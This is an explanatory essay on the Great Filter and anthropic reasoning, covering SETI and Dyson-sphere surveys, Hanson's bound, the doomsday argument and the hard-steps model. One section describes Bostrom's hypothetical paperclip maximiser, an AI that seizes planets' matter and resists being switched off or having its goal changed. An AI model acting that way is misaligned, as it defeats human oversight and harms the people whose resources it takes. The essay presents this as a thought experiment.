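# The Great Filter and anthropic selection: are observers likely to find themselves just before a filter?

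## The silent sky and how to reason from being an observer

A universe as large and old as ours should apparently contain many technological civilisations, but we have found only our own. This mismatch is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, must stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. His argument left open whether humanity has already passed the filter or has yet to meet it.

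Some writers think a catastrophe is probably near because we exist at our present stage and see no sign of other civilisations. If most civilisations at our level live shortly before something destroys them, they argue, then we probably do too. The dispute is partly about astronomy and partly about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, a problem in probability that philosophers have not settled.

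### A large, old galaxy

The Milky Way probably contains 100 to 400 billion stars and is about 100,000 light-years across, according to NASA's *Our Milky Way Galaxy*. ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe* gives a very rough estimate of 10²² to 10²⁴ stars for the whole universe. If one star in a billion ever gave rise to a civilisation, our galaxy alone would have had between 100 and 400 civilisations.

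They would also have had time to reach us. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler calculated that probes sent out by a single species, travelling well below the speed of light, would cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years, as recounted in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019). *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) gives a range of one million to 100 million years for settling the galaxy and compares this with the Earth's age of 4.46 billion years, which is more than forty times the upper figure. The galaxy's rocky planets are older than the Earth on average, at about 7 billion years. If technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) estimates that the typical civilisation began 2.5 billion years before ours.

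Yet no other civilization colonized the Earth. Crawford points out that if one had done so at any point in the past few billion years, our evolutionary history would not be intact.

How much follows from this is debatable. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a settlement front moving through a galaxy whose stars drift, and the galaxy filled up readily even with slow ships. They then gave settlements limited lifetimes and made suitable planets scarce. For some combinations of lifetime and scarcity, the galaxy reaches a steady state with many settled systems and many empty ones, and Earth could sit in an empty patch for a very long time. So the lack of visitors to Earth does not prove that the galaxy is empty, but this explanation works only if settlements die out and settlers are selective about planets.

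### What the telescopes have found

The best-known searches look for radio signals. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers more than 70,000 stars that fell within the beam of the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search picked up about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years hosts a transmitter that the search could have detected. That limit applies only to transmitters that operate in one frequency band and beam at Earth continuously with over two thousand times the effective power of the old Arecibo planetary radar.

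Radio silence is weak evidence. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models each habitable planet as moving at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it sends and receives signals. The paper estimates the probability that a signal from our stellar neighbourhood would have arrived during the roughly 65 years in which anyone on Earth has been able to notice one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability was below 0.42. It fell below 0.06 on the assumption that planets usually need about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did. On those numbers, we should expect to hear nothing. But every civilisation in the model stays on its own planet, so the result doesn't explain the absence of settlers from other stars.

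Expansion on the largest scale should be visible from much farther away. If a civilisation spread through its galaxy and collected much of the starlight with swarms of solar panels around many stars (known as Dyson spheres), it would have to release that energy as heat, making the galaxy glow in the infrared. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies from their stars, dust and central black holes, and looked for heat that these sources didn't explain. They found no galaxy that needed a Dyson sphere to explain its light. In galaxies with little star formation, the method can detect swarms that collect as little as 4 or 5% of the starlight. The null result implies that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host swarms that collect a quarter of their starlight.

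Earlier surveys covered far more galaxies with far less sensitivity. One examined roughly 100,000, but dusty galaxies look so much like industrialised ones that it could rule out only civilisations using more than 50 to 80% of the light. Another covered about three million and could detect only a galaxy that someone had enclosed completely. None of these surveys would have detected a civilisation that uses one per cent of its galaxy's starlight. The evidence against galaxy-wide industry is therefore good for extreme cases but weak for modest ones, and Crawford thinks astronomers have not searched nearly thoroughly enough to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

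### Why anything would expand: the paperclip maximiser

Other civilisations may prefer to stay at home or hide, but an explanation based on motive must hold for every civilisation, for as long as it lasts, and for everything it builds. Crawford sees only two serious explanations, that civilisations have been very rare or that they deliberately hide from us. Crawford doubts that many independent civilisations would all follow the same rule of hiding.

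Machines make it even harder to believe that every civilisation would prefer to stay at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI much more capable than its makers whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to expand even though no one programmed it to travel or to harm anyone. After using the steel on hand, it could make more paperclips from the iron in the rest of the Earth and then in other planets, and it could use the Sun's whole output to power the work. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either could greatly reduce the number of paperclips it makes. Once it had used up the solar system, sending a probe to the next star would take very few resources and yield another system's worth of material.

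The same steps follow if the machine's goal is to compute digits of pi or push a counter as high as it will go instead of making paperclips, since matter, energy and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Exceptions include goals that a fixed amount of resources satisfies completely and goals with a built-in limit on how far the machine may reach, which give it no reason to expand. But even a modest goal can lead to expansion if the machine must be ever more certain of having met it, because it can always run another check or build another defence. Paperclips therefore stand for a class of outcomes in which a powerful AI turns everything it can reach to an end that its makers would find worthless.

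We don't know whether anyone will ever build such a system, but the example matters to the Fermi puzzle because it shows that expansion doesn't require curiosity, overcrowding or biology. The machine would also have little need for habitable planets, so their scarcity would not limit its spread as it does for the settlers that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled.

### Selection effects

An observation selection effect occurs when how you come to make an observation affects what you are likely to see. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* gives the everyday example of queues. Suppose a shop has two queues, one twice as slow as the other, and you pick one at random on each visit. Half of your visits put you in the slow queue, but those visits last twice as long, so even without bad luck you spend two thirds of your total waiting time there. If someone taps you on the shoulder at a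 random moment while you wait, the odds are two to one that you are in the slow queue.

Existence is also a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers, so every civilisation that looks back will find that all the necessary steps happened on its own planet, however rarely they happen elsewhere. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation, and it needs a rule for turning "I am here" into a probability.

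### One coin, two answers

A hypothesis's prior probability is the probability you give it before taking some piece of evidence into account, and its posterior probability is the one you give it afterwards. To get the posteriors, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Two rules dominate the literature on anthropic reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you give each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you.

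*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) discusses a thought experiment in which the two rules give different answers. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms. You know the setup but cannot yet see the number on your door.

Under SSA you start at 50% for tails, because the coin is fair and you would have found yourself in some room either way. Then you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. On heads that was certain. On tails it had a chance of 10 in 1,000. The posterior for tails is

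(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.01,

so you should now be about 99% sure of heads.

Under SIA, you start by giving tails a hundred times the weight of heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could be you. Before you see your room number, your probability for tails is therefore 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then counts against tails by the same factor of a hundred, so you end at exactly 50%.

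To decide between SIA and SSA, Olum compares two experiments in which the answer is not in dispute. In each, an experimenter has a large pool of volunteers and fills ten rooms if the coin lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks the volunteers at random, being picked favours tails by a hundred to one, and you should reason according to SIA. If she promised you a place whatever the coin did, you learn nothing about the coin from being there, and SSA's numbers are correct. The dispute is therefore over whether coming into existence is more like winning a random draw or having a guaranteed place. Olum opts for the random draw. At most ten people could be promised a place, since only ten rooms are filled on heads, whereas all thousand people in God's rooms have the same evidence and ought to be able to reason alike. Others disagree, partly because SIA makes a crowded universe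 nearly certain before anyone has looked.

### Who counts

You can't apply SSA until you have fixed the reference class. Olum changes the example so that heads creates ten humans, while tails creates the same ten and also puts chimpanzees in the other 990 rooms. You know that you are a human in one of the first ten rooms, but your confidence in heads still depends on whether chimpanzees belong to your reference class. If they do, SSA makes you 99% sure of heads, as before. If they don't, perhaps because they cannot follow the argument, you were bound to be in one of the first ten rooms and the chance of heads stays at 50%.

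SIA avoids this problem, as Neal (2006) shows algebraically in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Let *C* be the number of observers in the reference class in a possible world, and *D* the number of those who have the same evidence as you. SSA multiplies the world's prior by *D/C*. Adding SIA first multiplies the prior by *C*, so the combined factor is *C* × *D/C* = *D*. The size of the class cancels out, provided the class includes everyone who could have your evidence.

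Neal would rather do without both assumptions. Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) weights each possible world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences, including all your memories. ("Indexical" information is information about which observer you are.) If each person in God's rooms has a tiny chance ε of matching all your memories, the chance that somebody matches is about 10ε on heads and 1,000ε on tails, which gives 99% for tails, as under SIA. The chance of a match in the first ten rooms is about 10ε either way, so finding yourself in one of them gives 50%. FNC and SIA give different answers only in a universe so large that an exact copy of you probably exists somewhere. The chance of a match can't rise above one, so beyond that point more observers no longer increase a world's weight under FNC.

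### The doomsday argument

The most famous use of SSA is the doomsday argument, which concerns the human race alone. Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed it, and Richard Gott arrived at a version independently. In Olum's example, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion people if the total is small, so someone who initially gave early extinction a 1% chance should raise that to about 91%. SIA exactly cancels this shift, because the long future contains a thousand times as many people who could have been you. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with demonstrating this cancellation in 1994 and argues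 that no rival to SIA can avoid the doomsday conclusion.

The cancellation is widely accepted, but it has at least one critic. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, reformulates the argument by averaging over the ways observers might be distributed through space. A preference for universes with more observers then has no effect on how many to expect locally. With or without this preference, Simpson estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year for the coming century.

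The doomsday argument uses only our position in the order of human births. The empty sky is further evidence about humanity's prospects, and people who reject the doomsday argument still have to account for it. Neal calls the argument absurd, but when he applies full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) to the lack of extraterrestrials nearby, he still finds some reason for pessimism, though milder than the doomsday argument's.

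## Hanson's argument for a Great Filter

Hanson first wrote up the argument in August 1996 and last revised it in September 1998. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) begins with what experts in different fields already believed. Biologists had plausible accounts of how each step from simple molecules to tool-using animals could happen. Astronomers knew of an enormous number of stars, and people who studied technology and economic growth expected our descendants to spread into space. Together, these views predict a crowded universe, but we see no sign of one, so at least one of the views must be wrong. It matters which, because some of them are about our past and others are about our future.

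### From spreading life to an empty sky

Life on Earth has moved into nearly every place where it can survive, and human societies have done much the same. Hanson attributes this to selection rather than an urge to explore. A few settlers are enough to fill a new niche, and those who succeed leave more descendants than those who stay behind. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples in Europe explored instead. Growth also runs out of room quickly on cosmic timescales. A population that grows by a tenth of a per cent a year multiplies by more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a million years, far more than the matter in the visible universe could support.

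Expansion also looks feasible. Hanson expected fast, self-copying machines weighing less than a kilogram within a few centuries. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how such a project might go. Machines would mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors, whose power would speed up the mining, dismantling the whole planet in about 31 years. The collectors would then power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram payload that builds copies of itself on arrival and settles the galaxy. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies. Even the design that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the Sun's output for the launch. With a 500-tonne payload, the launch would take between about 750 and 11,400 years.

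By the same calculation, civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

Hanson's next premise is that some of our descendants would expand into space even if most have no interest in doing so, provided that society stays competitive enough for its members to act on different views. Even people who spent their lives in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run bigger computers. In a mailing-list post in August 1996, Hanson suggested that a single individual would probably be enough to start an expansion.

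Settlers would then change their surroundings. They might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, which would alter the star's light. Within a million years of arriving, they might enclose stars or take them apart.

Finally, nothing we see in space looks altered. Jupiter and our asteroid belt are intact, and lifeless physical processes explain the light of other stars and galaxies well. Astronomers have looked harder since 1998, including in the infrared survey by Curtis and colleagues. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, studied about 20,000 galaxies and estimated that any energy-collecting swarms use less than 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight in a typical one. They left out galaxies with very active centres or intense star formation, where such swarms would be hardest to recognise. *Project Hephaistos*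 (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two stars whose excess infrared light had made them candidates for Dyson spheres. Earlier analyses had suggested that the extra light came from dusty galaxies in the background.

### Nine stages and a bound

Hanson divides the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation into nine stages:

1. the right star system, including organic molecules
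2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. an explosion of colonisation

The list may be incomplete, but if nothing in the visible universe has reached stage nine, at least one of the transitions must be extremely improbable. If life could also reach stage nine by some quite different route, we should expect more expanding civilisations, so our own route would have to be even harder to explain their absence.

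The argument also has a mathematical form. Let *N* be the number of potentially life-bearing planets, *p* the chance that one of them reaches the human stage, and *q* the chance that a human-stage civilisation goes on to expand. The expected number of expanding civilisations is *N* × *p* × *q*. If they arise independently of one another, the chance of there being none is about e^(−*Npq*). That is 37% when the expected number is one, but less than 1% when it is five and about one in 22,000 when it is ten. Since we see none, we can be fairly confident that

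*N* × *p* × *q* is not much more than 1.

In a technical appendix, Hanson derives this result by adding up the chances of an expansion starting in each region from which it could have reached us by now.

Suppose *N* is 10²², or roughly one planet for every star in the visible universe. Then *p* × *q* can't be much more than 10⁻²², and the possibilities look like this:

| Chance of reaching our stage (*p*) | Expected human-stage civilisations (*N* × *p*) | Highest likely chance of expanding (*q*) |
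|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10²⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻²² | 1 | no limit |

In the top row, 10²⁰ civilisations have reached our stage and almost none has gone further. Hanson gave the same one-in-10²⁰ figure in a mailing-list message of September 1996 and called the prospect terrifying. In the bottom row, we are probably the only civilisation in the visible universe to have reached this stage, so the empty sky is no evidence about *q*. Our chances might still be very good or very bad for other reasons.

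The third row shows that the filter can be dangerous even if little of it lies ahead. Twenty of the 22 factors of ten are behind us, yet our chance of starting an expansion is still at most about one in a hundred. Hanson makes this point in *Beware Future Filters* (2010) using a count of 10²⁰ stars. If even a tenth of that filter, measured in factors of ten, is still to come, our chance is under 1%.

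If *p* is one in a hundred, *q* must be tiny whether *N* covers millions of galaxies or only our own. Armstrong and Sandberg's 2.6 million galaxies would contain about 6 × 10¹⁷ stars if they were all about as large as ours. With one planet per star, *q* could be no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who doubts that anyone can travel between galaxies, and who distrusts the surveys of distant ones, might count only the 10¹¹ or so stars of the Milky Way, which raises the limit to about 10⁻⁹. But the smaller count makes it much easier to put the whole filter in the past, because *p* need only be as low as 10⁻¹¹.

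### Why an easy past is bad news

Since astronomy fixes *N*, any discovery that raises our estimate of *p* lowers the maximum plausible value of *q*. If you believed that *p* was 10⁻²² and then learned that it was 10⁻¹², your highest defensible estimate of humanity's chance of expanding would fall from near certainty to about one in ten billion.

Hanson therefore regards evidence of extraterrestrials as valuable but probably bad news. A radio signal from a civilisation like ours would show that reaching our stage is not so hard, and the nearer the source, the more such civilisations there are likely to be. Each search that finds nothing is mildly encouraging. For the same reason, Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the main obstacle, and fossils of complex animals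 there would rule out many of the later steps too.

Hanson says that this bound has a different basis from the doomsday argument, although the two sound similar. The bound comes from asking how likely an empty sky would be for different values of *N*, *p* and *q*, as one would with any other evidence. It requires no random draw and no reference class, whereas the strength of the doomsday argument varies greatly with one's other assumptions.

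But the bound doesn't show how the filter divides between *p* and *q*. That takes further evidence from biology or an argument about observers. Hanson guesses that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. His illustrative accounting has eleven steps that average one chance in a hundred each, and only the last involves avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonisation.

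### Ways to avoid the conclusion

Travel may be too hard because space between the stars could be harsher than it looks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. At that speed, they would send forty probes to each galaxy to make sure that one arrived, but two would be enough at 80% of light speed or less. Their plan also relies on machines that nobody has built, above all a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself from asteroid rock.

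These difficulties are a bigger obstacle to travel between galaxies than to crossing our own, where even slow probes would have had plenty of time. They could explain why nobody has crossed our galaxy only if travel between stars were practically impossible, not just slow or expensive.

**Engineering may leave no trace.** Perhaps nobody can build on the scale of a star, the most efficient structures look natural, or advanced life lives mainly on dark matter and leaves the stars alone. For distant galaxies, the argument's weakest premise is that expansion would be visible, because existing searches are so insensitive. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, who uses their method on the Sun's neighbourhood. The astronomer would confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years.

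Hanson's own *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998, listed in *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*) also fits badly with the idea that settlers use almost everything within reach. It models competition among colonists who can't travel faster than light, and predicts isolated oases like ours surrounded by large quiet regions full of unused resources. If that model is right, an untouched neighbourhood is weaker evidence that nobody has ever expanded.

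Even if settlers are all around us but hard to see from a distance, that doesn't explain why none of them has used the Earth or the asteroids.

**We may live in a zoo.** Aliens may have set our solar system aside as a nature reserve. A few reserves in a busy universe would be unsurprising, but our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so unless large-scale engineering is invisible, nearly everything we can see would have to be part of the reserve. Hanson calls this a "common zoo" and thinks it would take remarkable coordination. Civilisations across the universe would have to agree on what to preserve, keep out anyone who wanted the resources and silence anyone who wanted to talk to us. With the power of a single star, a sender anywhere in the visible universe could occasionally transmit a narrow-band signal that we could detect.

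The zoo scenario becomes easier if faster-than-light travel is possible, since the first civilisation to expand could then impose its rules on all the others. Bostrom sees no way to rule it out conclusively but considers other explanations more plausible.

**Civilisations may choose to stay home.** Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a civilisation either destroys itself or loses its taste for territory and aggression. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive. Hanson replies that this can explain a substantial part of the filter only if nearly every civilisation in a situation like ours ends up that way, and that Sagan, Newman and Papagiannis give no reason to expect this. If 99% of civilisations stayed home for ever, that would account for two of the twenty factors of ten needed in the top row of the table.

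Bostrom adds that a civilisation might change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, apply the same standard to economic, political and biological obstacles.

Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, discuss a more developed version of the idea, the "sustainability solution", on which civilisations that grow exponentially collapse before anyone can see them, while the survivors grow slowly or stop. But slow growth isn't enough, because a civilisation whose settled stars doubled in number only once every 27 million years would still fill the Milky Way within a billion years. The survivors would have to stop growing almost completely for as long as they lasted.

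Wilman and colleagues also report the objection that astronomers have barely begun to search and there is no paradox to explain. They reply that an explosion of colonisation would have been obvious by now. Their reply is convincing for our own solar system but less so for distant galaxies.

### What a filter ahead would have to be like

Suppose again that 10²⁰ civilisations have reached our stage. A danger that destroys nine out of ten leaves 10¹⁹, and we should still see signs of them throughout the sky. Even if only one in a million escaped nuclear war or ecological collapse, 10¹⁴ would be left, and Hanson concedes that most of the filter would still need explaining. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in 2014, arguing that global warming might kill 900 million out of every billion civilisations, but not 999,999,999.

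Such dangers can still be serious. A war that destroys nine in ten civilisations would barely help explain why we see no others, but it could be the most likely way for ours to end.

Bostrom uses the requirement to narrow down the candidates. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor ones because some civilisations would be lucky. Temporary collapses don't work either, since a species on a planet much older than ours could have failed a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. The best candidate, in Bostrom's view, is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. (AI is a complicated case, because a machine that destroyed its makers might itself expand.)

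Several dangers could also have a large combined effect. If one civilisation in a hundred survived each of ten independent dangers, one in 10²⁰ would survive all ten. But the dangers probably wouldn't be independent. A civilisation careful enough to survive the first few would be better than average at surviving the rest, so the later dangers would stop a smaller share of the civilisations that reached them.

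Even human extinction might not be a filter. In his later post *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that the Earth may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years. If a disaster spared simple animals, or perhaps only complex cells, another intelligent species could evolve in that time, and the disaster would only have caused a delay. This assumes that big brains evolve fairly readily once complex life exists, which Hanson infers from how steadily brains have grown over the past half billion years.

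A late filter could, however, stop civilisations from expanding without killing anyone. The chance *q* is the chance that a civilisation survives multiplied by the chance that a survivor expands, and the empty sky limits only the product. If travel between the stars is impossible, *q* is zero even for a civilisation that flourishes at home for a billion years. In that case, as Hanson notes, we would have a good chance of surviving but little chance of spreading to other stars.

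Too much coordination could be a less pleasant non-destructive filter. Hanson attributes most of the familiar catastrophes to too little coordination, because a world government might have prevented them. But a world government might also forbid anyone to leave, for fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually grow more powerful than it. To count as a filter, it would have to maintain the ban for as long as life survived. Hanson finds that unlikely, but the death of all life on Earth seems unlikely too, and he is about equally worried about both. He can't say whether more world government would make us safer. Bostrom likewise counts a permanent totalitarian regime, protected by surveillance and mind control, as an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy humanity's potential even if everyone lived.

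Astronomers might one day tell the two kinds of filter apart. Haqq-Misra and colleagues would welcome the discovery of many planets with stable, energy-intensive technology, because it would show that civilisations can get through the stage we are in now. By Hanson's reasoning, the same discovery would mean that *p* is fairly high and *q* is therefore very low. Both could be right. If those civilisations were very old and had never expanded beyond their home systems, we could expect to survive but not to expand.

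## How much of the filter may already be behind us

The empty sky limits only *p* × *q*, so what it implies about the stages ahead depends on how hard it is for a planet to reach our stage. We can't measure *p* directly because we know of only one living planet. The main clues are the timing of events in Earth's history and what we know and don't know about how life begins.

### Five locks and one hour

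In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar lengths of time.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out Carter's argument. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared early in the Sun's life. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do mostly produce it late. We appeared late, which fits the second case.

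Carter concluded that our evolution included a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. To illustrate a surprising consequence, Hanson supposes that you have one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. You would succeed in only about one attempt in ten thousand. The last column covers only those successes.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
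|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but in successful attempts both take the same time on average. A very hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment of the hour. Making it ten times harder divides the chance of success at every moment by ten, so successes become rarer but their timing doesn't change. If all *n* hard steps are completed in a window of length *T*, each therefore takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end.

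The time Earth has left is a clue to the number of hard steps. If complex life can survive for about another billion years, out of a total of some 5.3 billion, the best fit is about four steps. Carter thought there were one or two, because he expected Earth to stay habitable for much longer. Hanson's reading of the fossil record suggested seven to nine, about 0.3 billion years apart, which predicts that only about 0.3 billion years remain. Climate models now give several times that. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) argue in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* for an even longer future, of up to 1.8 billion years, which would point to two or three hard steps. The gaps between steps, and the time left after the last one, vary so much in length that none of these counts is firm.

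We couldn't work out *p* even from an exact count of hard steps, because a step with odds of one in a hundred and one with odds of one in 10⁵⁰ would produce the same timing. As Graham and colleagues note, a single hard step could make intelligence extremely rare.

Hanson's calculation divides the whole filter into eleven steps averaging one chance in 100, which multiply to one in 10²². The first step is getting the right planet and star, the next nine are biological, and only the last is still ahead of us. If the filter were split evenly, we would have about a one per cent chance of getting through that last step. But the timing doesn't require an even split. If just one of the biological steps had odds of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the total odds would be the same without any filter ahead.

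Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of transitions at four (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would typically take. They used a log-uniform prior, which gives every factor of ten the same probability. They found that the typical times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many factors of ten, and that there is a substantial chance that fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁴ produces intelligence. A rate that low would put the whole filter behind us. However, extremely hard steps fit the dates about as well as moderately hard ones, so the estimated difficulty depends heavily on the range the prior allows.

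### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the oceans did. This is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems, because observers may not have had time to evolve on planets where life started late. Kipping (2025) gives an example in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. If intelligence needs 3.7 billion years to evolve and the Earth will stay habitable for another 0.9 billion, life here had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago, or we would never have existed. The lock model also allows for an early start. If four hard steps are completed in 5.3 billion years, the first has about a one in seven chance of falling within the first 200 million years, however hard it is.

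Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, concluded that life's early start is some evidence that life arises easily, but is compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of it arising. Their result depended more on the choice of prior than on the date life began.

Kipping makes the best case on the other side. He compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly on planets like the early Earth with the hypothesis that it starts slowly, and calculates the smallest factor by which the dates could favour the first. With current estimates, this is the total lifespan of the biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of about 4 to 1, and chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living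 things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. That gives 5.3 / (2 × 0.2), or about 13 to 1. Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up, and that conditions like the early Earth's may be rare.

Odds of 13 to 1 would take someone from 50% to 93% confidence that life starts quickly. But they don't rule out very rare life, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Once life is slow to start, making it slower hardly worsens the fit, so a hypothesis on which life starts on one planet in a trillion fits the evidence about as well as one on which it starts on one in a thousand. Anyone with independent reasons to think life very rare, from chemistry for instance, can still think so after a factor of 13 against it. Even if life does start easily, that rules out only one candidate for an early filter.

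### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that hard steps are needed to explain Carter's coincidence. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans.

The main reason for calling these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but there are other possible explanations for that. Earlier or parallel versions may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first organisms to take a step may have filled the niches that later ones would have needed. They may also have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible, as oxygen-producing microbes did when they changed the atmosphere in which life began.

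Complex cells turned free-living photosynthetic bacteria into permanent parts of themselves more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists long believed the first event was unique, until they recognised what had happened in *Paulinella*. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about the second event.

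Carter had also said it was hard to think of anything that could have delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues propose that a lack of oxygen did. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere reached roughly its modern level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so nothing like us could have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history.

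This is a serious alternative explanation of the timing, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. A step can require oxygen and still be very improbable once oxygen is available. They also allow that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, which would make the hard steps geological instead of biological. Researchers have not since agreed that the steps were easy. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), for example, treats the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, much as Carter did.

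The Great Filter doesn't depend on the hard-steps model, although Mills and colleagues write that it does. Hanson's bound comes from the absence of visible alien civilizations, and if the steps behind us were easy, the limit on *q* would only be tighter.

### What wide uncertainty does to the paradox

Estimates of the number of civilisations usually start with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

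"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose that nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, there is one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because several factors sometimes come out low together.

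Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the real equation. First they recombined guesses from the published literature, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they used their own ranges, most of which covered a few factors of ten. The range for the origin of life was much wider, because the rate could be almost unimaginably low if life required many molecules to come together in the right order by luck. They described this rate with a bell curve over its exponent, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten.

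The result was an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy like ours but a median of 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the Milky Way and 38% for the observable universe, before counting our failure to find other civilisations as evidence. Counting it raised the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the Milky Way and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The lowest figures are based only on a search of a thousand stars, and the highest on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

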